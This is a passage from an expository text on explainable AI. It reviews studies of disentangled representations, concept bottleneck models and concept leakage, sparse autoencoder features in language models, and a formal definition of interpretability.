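A single score for a whole representation can hide differences in how hard people find it to understand. The variational autoencoder had the same DCI score on dSprites and Sinelines, but on a seven-point scale people rated its difficulty above 6 on dSprites, close to the plain autoencoder, and about 4 on Sinelines, level with the true factors. Comments from a small pilot study suggest that Sinelines was easier because its sliders had clearer effects. One participant quickly found a slider for the slope and another for the height. On dSprites, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, which another participant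 found confusing.

A person can also reach a target without understanding the model, by moving each slider until the agreement stops rising. Ross and colleagues considered whether the disentangled models had merely made this blind search easier, since a plain autoencoder can often draw a wider range of pictures, which leaves more to search. But the model with the true factors could draw every Sinelines curve exactly, and people still did best with it. In the pilot study, one participant named all five true factors of dSprites while working on the first target, but could not tell what the plain autoencoder's sliders did.

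### A simpler test that failed

Ross and colleagues also tried a task modelled on earlier interpretability studies. Participants used example pictures to judge whether one hidden variable was low, medium or high in a new picture. In one version, participants were right on Sinelines 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder but only 65% with the true factors.

Participants had matched pictures by eye without working out what the variable meant. This was sometimes very easy with the autoencoder, because its examples of high and low values varied so little. With the true factors, some questions were almost impossible to answer. A shape rotated by nearly 0 degrees looks the same as one rotated by nearly 360, but the first counted as "low" and the second as "high". Similarly, nobody can see the frequency of a wave whose amplitude is close to zero. A variable can therefore match a true factor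 exactly and still be hard to read from a picture.

### Handwritten digits

The slider test does not need a list of true factors, so Ross and colleagues could also use it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has no such list. Here each participant used only one model, with 15 people per model and a target of 75% agreement. People reached 38% of the targets with a plain autoencoder, 40% with a variational autoencoder and 51% with InfoGAN. They reached 62% with β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder that penalises statistical dependence between its variables. They did best, at 73%, with a version of β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit.

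Ten other people thought aloud while using three of these models, and could write a name next to each slider. For the model trained with labels, several independently chose names related to rotation or thickness. For β-TCVAE the names were less consistent, and some described a mixture, such as "3-5-6" for a slider that changed one digit into another. All ten said it was helpful to choose the digit directly. The clearest improvement thus came from a variable for a concept people already had, and the model needed labels to learn it.

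The researchers kept only participants who had reached at least one of the seven targets, which removed more people from the groups with difficult models. With ten variables instead of five, 42% of participants remained in the plain autoencoder group and 88% in the group whose model was trained with labels. The reported completion rates for these two models, 35% and 71%, probably understate the difference between them.

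Other evidence for a link between disentanglement and interpretability does not involve people. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) found a positive correlation between the two in systems that recommend films, books and other products. To measure interpretability, they trained a classifier to predict each factor and used LIME and SHAP to see which variables it relied on. A representation scored highly if different classifiers relied on different variables. DCI's disentanglement score measures much the same thing, and they calculated it from the same classifiers, so the correlation is weak evidence that people would understand the variables.

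### Separate but scrambled

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that disentanglement is not sufficient for interpretability. They imagine a person who has a knob for each property of a picture and can watch the model's variables. If she turns the knob for size and can tell which variable responds and how, she can also call that variable "size" without changing the word's meaning.

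They call a representation aligned with a person's concepts if it makes this possible. In the simplest case, alignment has two conditions:

- D1: each variable depends on only one factor, and stays the same when the others change.
- D2: as that factor increases, the variable either always rises or always falls, on average.

They prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement if the random noise in the variables is independent. Alignment also requires D2, so it is the stronger requirement.

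A variable can satisfy D1 and fail D2. Suppose that a shape comes in five sizes and that one variable codes them as follows:

| True size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the variable | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The variable responds only to size, and every size has its own value, so no information about size is lost. If no other variable carries information about size, the mutual information gap for size is 1, the highest possible score. But as size increases from 1 to 5, the variable takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, so the rank correlation between the two is 0.3. When the variable rises from 2 to 3, the shape shrinks from size 4 to size 1. An explanation that a score is high "because this variable is above 3" would refer to sizes 3 and 5 but not to size 4.

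With five sizes, a person could look up each value in the table. She could not do that for a scrambled variable with thousands of values, and she would have no way to guess the values between those she had seen.

Most measures of disentanglement do not test D2, so Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately. Calculating DCI with predictors that are weighted sums tests both at once, but this is too strict because it would penalize a variable that equals the square of the size, even though that variable always rises with size.

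Researchers can also ask people whether a relation is monotonic, meaning that it always goes in the same direction. The method in *ScoreDial* (2026) lets a user request how much of a visual property a generated image should show, such as the translucency of a bar of soap. Fifteen people rated 40 such images without knowing the requested amounts, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those amounts. A similar test with the slip resistance of tyres gave 0.83. These ratings support something like D2 but not D1, because the raters did not judge whether other properties of the soap or tyres had changed.

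D2 works well for size but not for shape or rotation, because squares, ellipses and hearts have no natural order and rotation returns to its starting point. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to groups of variables. A model could, for example, represent shape with three yes-or-no variables, which a person could name as a group. Variables may mix within a group as long as people can follow the relation and work backwards from the variables to the property. Which properties can share a group depends on psychology, so user studies are needed to test whether people can follow a particular mixture. People may cope with a group that mixes horizontal and vertical position, but probably not with one that mixes the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky.

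### Whose factors?

Disentanglement is usually defined by the factors that generated the data, but people may think in other terms. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple, whose appearance results from biological processes in the tree. Most people know nothing about these processes and think about how red the apple is instead. A model with a separate variable for each process would be perfectly disentangled, but most people could not name any of its variables.

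Whitney's example of share prices, in which the best factor is a blend of news, consumer confidence and interest rate expectations, raises the same problem. He also invents a more extreme case, a set of videos in which every pixel changes hue in proportion to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled representation would match this rule exactly, but most English speakers would find it easier to use a table listing the colour change for each English name. Whitney expects disentangled representations to be interpretable mainly in areas such as vision, where people are good at working out what produced the things they see.

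These examples also bear on whether disentanglement is necessary. Suppose that a market has two independent factors,

a = n + c and b = n − c

where n is the tone of the news and c is consumer confidence. A model with the variables n and c would count as entangled, since n is half of a + b and c is half of a − b. Yet n and c are the variables that people can name. The model fails a test based on the true factors and passes one based on people's own concepts. People need variables that are separate in the second sense, and the two kinds of separation coincide only when people happen to think in terms of the true factors.

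The right concepts also depend on the person. A doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but it may mean nothing to a patient. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath et al., 2026) starts from the vocabulary of professional racing coaches, who divide a driver's ability into six skills, such as vehicle handling and gaze control. The researchers gave each skill its own group of variables and used results from driving drills as labels. In training, they also swapped one skill's variables between two drivers and required the predicted driving to reflect the swapped skill.

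They then compared how well each group predicted the drill results for its own skill with how well it predicted those for the other skills. The ratio of the first to the second was 3.25, compared with 1.12 for β-VAE, which did not use the coaches' categories. The model's estimates of overall skill also agreed well with a coach's independent ratings of 22 drivers (rank correlation 0.81). That comparison used one overall figure per driver, so it does not show whether the coach would recognise the six separate skills in the model.

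Even perfect alignment does not guarantee that people will understand an explanation, because they may be inattentive or have too much to read. *Clarity* (2026) describes a study in which people saw up to 70 of a model's concepts and had to judge from these alone whether its answer was right. It reports that overly dense or inconsistent sets of concepts confused participants. Alignment also does not have to be perfect. Marconato and colleagues note that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what words mean, and that a model for judging whether apples are ripe needs to have the same concept of red as people, but not of blue.

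### Concept bottleneck models

If people need variables that match their own concepts, a designer can train a model on those concepts directly. A concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

concepts = g(picture) and answer = f(concepts)

The first part, g, is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to predict concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped chest. The second part, f, computes the answer from the concept values alone, often as a weighted sum. A user can read these values and change them. If the model has missed the stripes on a bird's chest, she can set "striped chest" to "yes" and see whether the answer changes. A person can work through f by hand, but g is as opaque as any other neural network.

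The two parts can learn separately or together. Joint training minimises

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* points out a difficulty when the given concepts are not enough for the task. Either the model's answers are less accurate, or joint training puts other useful information into the concept variables. In the second case, nobody can tell from the concept values what the model actually used.

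### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information that does not belong to its concept. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with dSprites. They train a network to predict a shape's kind and size from fully labelled pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. They then freeze this network and train a second model on its two outputs to predict whether a shape is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. Kind and size are unrelated to position, so the second model can do better than guessing only if position has leaked into the outputs.

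Labels did not prevent this because the network was trained only on centred shapes, so it was not trained to give the same reading when a shape moves. Its size readings might, for instance, be slightly larger near one corner than near the other, and the second model could use that difference.

Leakage can also occur with familiar pictures. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which should be impossible because both animals have both. The model expresses each concept as a number between 0 and 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that such numbers can encode more than the probability that the concept is present. In an invented example, "fur" could be 0.97 for every dog and 0.93 for every cat. Rounding these values to yes or no would correctly show that every animal has fur. But the rule "dog if fur is above 0.95" would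 also identify every animal correctly, and an explanation that cites fur would make no sense.

Correcting a value in this model could also make its answer wrong. A user who sees that a cat has fur and sets the value to 1 would change the answer from "cat" to "dog". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting concepts can make a leaky model less accurate, because a person's edit supplies only the intended information and removes whatever else the value carried.

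Concept accuracy therefore does not reveal leakage, and leakage may even improve the accuracy of the answers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it classify a person as male. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate scores for leakage of unintended information about the task and leakage of information about other concepts.

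Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the best possible predictions improve when they use the concept variables. They prove that this improvement cannot exceed the information that the supposedly excluded factors give about the answer. In the dSprites example, that is at most one bit if the two corners are equally common. They also prove that an aligned representation has no leakage, because each of its variables depends only on its own concept. Disentanglement is enough to prevent leakage here, since even a scrambled size variable would not reveal position.

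Some of the same researchers had earlier designed GlanceNets, which combine a variational autoencoder with concept labels to encourage alignment. If a picture contains concepts unlike any in the training data, a GlanceNet makes no prediction, which guards against the kind of leakage seen in the dSprites example. Marconato and colleagues criticise the design because it aligns variables with generative factors instead of a person's own concepts, and because it needs a moderate number of labels.

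### Concept labels compared with disentanglement

*Is Disentanglement all you need?* compared concept bottleneck models with two alternatives on dSprites and a set of coloured 3D shapes. One was a variational autoencoder trained on pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors. The other was a post-hoc method that looks for concepts in the inner layers of a trained network.

The post-hoc method used only 500 labelled pictures, about 1% of the concept labels, but its success depended on what the original network had been trained to do. It recovered the shape accurately when the network had been trained to identify shapes, but less accurately when the network had been trained only to tell hearts from other shapes, presumably because that task did not require distinguishing squares from ellipses. The original network's accuracy was high on all the tasks, so measuring it would not have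 revealed the problem.

The variational autoencoder had trouble with what the researchers call quiet concepts, which change the picture only a little. They made two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions, spaced far apart in one version and close together in the other. The autoencoder was worse at learning shape, size and rotation when the positions were far apart. Like β-VAE's, its training favors whatever most improves the redrawn picture. The concept bottleneck model was much less affected because its training rewards every concept directly.

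A difference in colour can also change the pixels a lot or a little. In another test, shapes were either green or a second colour, and how well the models learned the concept depended strongly on the second colour. But how much a property changes the pixels is a poor guide to its importance. A small mark on a medical scan may matter more than anything else in the picture, and a method that learns by redrawing pictures could easily miss it.

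Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem, but someone has to choose and label the concepts, and the labels may be poor. CUB, a set of bird photographs often used for these models, gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a bird photographed from behind can be labeled "striped chest" even though its chest is not visible.

### Do concepts help people make decisions?

Recent user studies have tested whether people make better decisions with concept bottleneck models. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images each, and 104 lay people played blackjack. A model suggested diagnoses to the first group and moves to the second.

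Blackjack players who saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made better moves than those who saw only its suggestion. Letting players change the concepts as well did not significantly improve their moves further. In the skin study, seven of the participants made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Their changes generally left the concepts at least as accurate, but did not make the diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the people gave the concepts different weights. A person may therefore understand each concept and still be unable to predict how the model will use it. The groups were small, however, with 13 blackjack players for each version of the model and its explanations.

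*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies with 705 people in total. In each study, one group worked alone, a second saw only the model's answer, a third saw the answer and six concepts, and a fourth could also change the concepts. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

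| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the first study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" that are partly a matter of opinion. The concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with seeing only the model's answer, but they did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, 68% of those who saw fixed concepts gave the right answer, compared with 55% of those who saw only its answer.

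In the second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, a less familiar task with concepts that they could see in the picture. Again, neither group with concepts did significantly better overall than the group that saw only the answer. But about a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. The rest of that group were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was only just significant. Including those who made no changes, the group changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

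The people who used the controls may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the inactive participants had no such effect in the email study. The conditions in the sparrow study also favoured the model. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. They had trained the two parts of the model separately, so the second part could not learn to use leaked information. Even so, when asked whether the model could do the task better than a novice, the people who changed concepts rated it lower than those who saw only its answers.

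## Do the features extracted from large trained networks make them explainable?

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose and label its concepts in advance. Nobody did this for the large language models now in use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, therefore look for meaningful variables in the activations of finished models. They call these variables features, and their best-known tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder.

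### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the variables in a layer, and many neurons respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be convenient if each neuron in an image classifier fired for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

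According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. With directions 120 degrees apart, the activations could be:

| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
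|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three colours and neuron 2 with two of them, so neither stands for a single colour. The network can still recover each colour by multiplying the activations by that colour's values in the table and adding the results. A red picture gives 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only red.

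If red and green are both present, their activations add to (0.5, 0.87). The test then gives 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and nothing for blue, which is the right pair of colours at half strength. If all three colours are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same result as when no colour is present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues studied this with a small network that compresses a list of features x and then tries to recover it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives its equations as

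h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, which a negative b can cancel. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes such interference as the distortion a network accepts in return for more capacity.

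### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this compression. It takes the activations h of one layer and computes a much longer list of variables z, most of them zero. It then uses z to rebuild the activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each variable in z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise

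‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight.

The colour example shows why the penalty matters. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of every colour doesn't change the reconstruction. The values (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild the activations of a red picture exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, in which only red is active. The penalty also makes active values slightly too small. In this example, the loss is lowest when the value for red is 0.95 rather than 1. A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest values.

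Real autoencoders are far larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders with 73,728 features for the 2,304 activations in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

The features come without names, so another language model usually proposes a description of each one based on texts that activate it. A detection score then measures how well the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a score of 0.94 out of 1 for a feature described as adverbs of frequency, such as "often".

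A sparse autoencoder, like a disentangled representation, is meant to have each variable stand for one property. But researchers apply it after the network is trained, and it has many more variables than the layer it describes. It is also trained for sparsity instead of independence, so "dog" and "fur" can be separate features even though they often occur together. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine the right variables, and sparsity is the extra assumption that is supposed to do so.

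How much these features explain depends on whether they are separate, faithful to the network, nameable and complete.

### Separateness

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features separate concepts that the researchers already knew. They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and labelled each for four concepts:

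| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

One of the sentences, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment and is about science. The team could also set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, to any level up to 1.

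They fed the sentences to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations. One type, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the differences between two sentences' activations. They compared these autoencoders with single neurons, existing autoencoders trained on ordinary text, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labels for one concept.

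The first measure was the mean correlation coefficient between the concepts and their best-matching features. Probes scored well above the autoencoders until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9. Sparse shift and top-k autoencoders generally scored highest among the methods without labels. The autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences, so concept-specific data may not be necessary.

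The features scored high on DCI's disentanglement measure because most predicted only one concept. Simple classifiers could also recover every concept almost perfectly. But the features scored low on completeness because concepts were usually spread over several of them. Classifiers generally improved little beyond about ten features per concept.

All these scores measure correlation. To test cause and effect, Mueller and colleagues changed the features while the language model was running, which is known as steering. For each concept value, such as "science", they took the most correlated feature and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. From these changes they calculated

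selectivity = effect on the intended value / sum of effects on the other concepts' values

They also calculated independence, which is the same intended effect divided by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' features had on that value. The table shows the averages when science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1, with the best single result in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Model | Selectivity | Independence |
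|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Pythia-70M | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) |
| ReLU | Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| Top-k | Pythia-70M | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) |
| Top-k | Gemma-2-2B | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Sparse shift | Pythia-70M | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) |
| Sparse shift | Gemma-2-2B | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Since the sum covers all the values of three other concepts, each side effect may still be smaller than the intended one. Steering generally pushed the intended concept in the right direction. After the researchers raised a science feature, for instance, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. But steering usually affected unrelated concepts too. Choosing features by their estimated influence on the output, instead of by correlation,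 made the effects larger and slightly less selective.

To test whether the features interfere with one another, the team changed two at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Suppose one feature adds 3 to "science" and 1 to "positive", and another adds 1 to "science" and 2 to "positive". Changing both adds 4 to "science" and 3 to "positive", the sum of their separate effects, even though each feature affects both concepts.

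A feature can therefore respond to only one concept in the input and still affect others in the output. An explanation such as "the model wrote this because the science feature was active" may then be incomplete, because the same feature may also have changed the tone. The study shows that high disentanglement scores do not guarantee selective control, but it used simple generated sentences, four concepts and two small models, so it does not show how often control fails in large models.

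### Faithfulness

Some researchers hope that sparse autoencoders will find the features a network really uses. If a network has one true set of features, autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller ones trained on Pythia-160M.

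Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The two studies used different models and matching rules. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger autoencoders share fewer features, so the GPT-2 figures may overstate the agreement to expect in large models.

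The unstable features, those that did not recur, had less effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions that left out some of the features. Removing stable features harmed the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also active less often and more likely to respond to fragments of words.

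Unstable features are not just noise, however, because different runs found different directions within much the same region of the activation space. In a test with artificial data, 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 came back in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the rotation of size and position, the data fix the plane but not the axes. Longer training did not solve the problem, since about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

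Korznikov and colleagues asked whether common tests can distinguish learned features from partly random ones. They trained autoencoders while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction could move at most about 37 degrees.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
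| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned much, because training could adjust their other parts and even 37 degrees leaves considerable room. The results show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, but they do not show that trained features are meaningless. Recurrence is a more demanding test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

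### Nameability

Automatic descriptions of features vary in quality. Paulo and Belrose found an average detection score of 0.72, with a quarter of descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A high score does not mean that a feature is important to the network, since Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high scores for features of the random GPT-2.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatically generated feature names are good enough to use. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, all from existing lists of named features. In one task, detecting texts that contained a concept, the sparse autoencoder feature with that name had an average AUC of 0.695. Difference-in-means, a much simpler method, reached 0.942. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it and uses the result as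 a direction. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

However, the simpler methods had access to labelled examples. When the researchers used the same examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' AUC rose to 0.917. The autoencoders evidently contained good detectors for most of the concepts, but choosing features by their automatic names often meant choosing the wrong ones.

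The other task was to make the model write about the concept. A language model gave the results a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well they included the concept, followed the instructions and read as fluent text. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and autoencoder features 0.165. Choosing features with labelled examples did not help on this task. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that detecting a concept and controlling it are different things.

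User studies have asked people about the names given to features. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models, which turn pictures into embeddings, lists of numbers that the model can relate to text. Its method, CEDAR, learns a rotation of the embedding without adding new variables. It keeps the few largest values after rotation, then rotates back, and training minimises the resulting error. CEDAR names each new axis after the word whose embedding is closest to it.

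In the first study, 23 people compared two lists of five concepts for each of eight pictures and tended to prefer CEDAR's list to a recent sparse autoencoder's. In the second, 22 people saw six concepts per picture, three from each method, and chose the relevant ones. They more often chose at least two of CEDAR's three. In the third, 21 people rated written descriptions of ten pictures. They rated descriptions based on CEDAR's few active values nearly as highly as those based on the full embedding, and much more highly than those from equally sparse embeddings without the rotation.

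Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent entanglement comes from poorly chosen axes rather than too few dimensions. Their studies were small and compared CEDAR with only one autoencoder. The studies also tested whether the words suited the picture, which can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model. A rotation also cannot give three colours separate axes in two dimensions. In another of their tests, extra variables made descriptions shorter. With a quarter of the variation in the embeddings left unexplained, the sparsest autoencoder needed an average of 4.2 active values per picture, compared with 11.5 for CEDAR.

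### Completeness

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect. The usual measure is

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

and the top-k autoencoders in the main GPT-2 experiment reached 0.89, so about 11% of the variation was missing from the features altogether.

A list of features can be incomplete even when it reconstructs the activations well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, top-k autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them, while three other advanced types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among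 the most common. A list like this could easily miss a pattern that affects few cases, such as the one the pneumonia researchers feared for pregnant women.

We have no list of a real network's true features to check against, but comparing autoencoders from different training runs hints at how many features each run misses. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good descriptions. One, with a detection score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another autoencoder responded to something unrelated, so anyone who trained only that autoencoder would not have known about the feature.

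Even a complete list of features would cover only one layer, and not the computation before and after it.

### The case for using imperfect features

Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that some of the poor results come from how researchers choose and label features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose a steering strength to suit each feature, whereas they say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all.

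Steering with tags from several of the sites scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a light form of retraining that had far outperformed autoencoders in the original test. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap mostly closed when the judge rated only how well the text included the concept. Because the method keeps only the best matches, it shows that some of an autoencoder's features have reliable names, but not that most do.

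Another defence, suggested by Paulo and Belrose, is to treat the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of what the network uses. Different training runs can then give different but useful descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those most likely to recur and briefly retrained them. The resulting autoencoders were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as before.

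When researchers already know which concept to look for, Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes and difference-in-means, because they work better than sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Researchers can then test each feature they find by steering, which means changing the feature and watching the output. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it a poor way to run a product, but a good way to find out whether a feature's label is right.

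## Can explainability be given a single formal definition?

Researchers judge saliency maps, decision trees and sparse autoencoders by different tests, and a model can pass one test and fail another. A formal definition would give researchers a common standard. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues published the most developed recent attempt, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, in June 2026. Other researchers start from how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, or define an explanation as a set of features that guarantees the model's output.

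### A user with a vocabulary and limited time

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a user, who has a fixed vocabulary and a way of deciding how far each word applies. She might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore "small and round" to degree 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Her time and computing power are limited, so a rule with a thousand conditions is no use to her even if she knows every word in it. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions:

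- alignment: the model's concepts change in the same direction as hers
- dependence: the output depends on nothing but those concepts
- simplicity: the model combines the concepts only in ways she can handle

If enlarging an apple raises the user's rating of its size, alignment requires the model's value for "size" to rise too. It can rise by any amount, because people's units are arbitrary. This requirement is close to condition D2 of Marconato and colleagues, that a variable should always move in the same direction as its factor. As for dependence, turning an apple upside down does not change its roundness or size, so a model that uses only those two properties must give the same answer for both positions.

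Simplicity is harder to write down, because nobody can list every formula that a user could follow. Barbiero and colleagues instead describe a family of functions by an operation that leaves its members unchanged. For linear functions, the operation is to average the values on either side of a point:

[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] / 2 = f(c)

Here is the test at c = 1 with δ = 1:

| Function | f(2) | f(0) | Average | f(1) |
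|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(c) = c | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f(c) = c² | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The straight line passes, but the square fails because its average is c² + δ², which is too high by δ² at every point. A user who can handle only linear functions therefore excludes the square, while another user might accept it.

Other operations identify other families of functions. For example, if a function ignores a concept, changing only that concept leaves the function's value unchanged, which gives a way to express sparsity. A limit on the number of concepts may be necessary, because a weighted sum of a thousand concepts also passes the averaging test.

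### Turning the conditions into penalties and architectures

Each condition has a penalty that is zero when the model meets it. Training then minimises

error + λ₁ × misalignment + λ₂ × outside dependence + λ₃ × complexity

where the λs set how much each penalty counts. The misalignment penalty applies whenever the user ranks one object above another and the model does not.

The penalty for outside dependence compares two gradients, one showing which small changes to the input affect the output and the other showing which affect the concepts. With one output and one concept, it comes to

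1 − cos²(angle between the gradients)

Suppose the inputs are a shape's size and position, the only concept is "size", and the output is size plus position. The gradients of the output and the concept are then 45 degrees apart, and the penalty is 0.5. The penalty would be 0 if the output depended only on size, and 1 if it depended only on position.

For the complexity penalty, Barbiero and colleagues let δ in the averaging rule become very small. The rule then requires the function's second derivative to be zero. The second derivative is 0 for a straight line and 2 for x².

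Penalties encourage the conditions but do not guarantee them. In a test on artificial data, penalising outside dependence at a single point made the output follow the concept near that point but not elsewhere.

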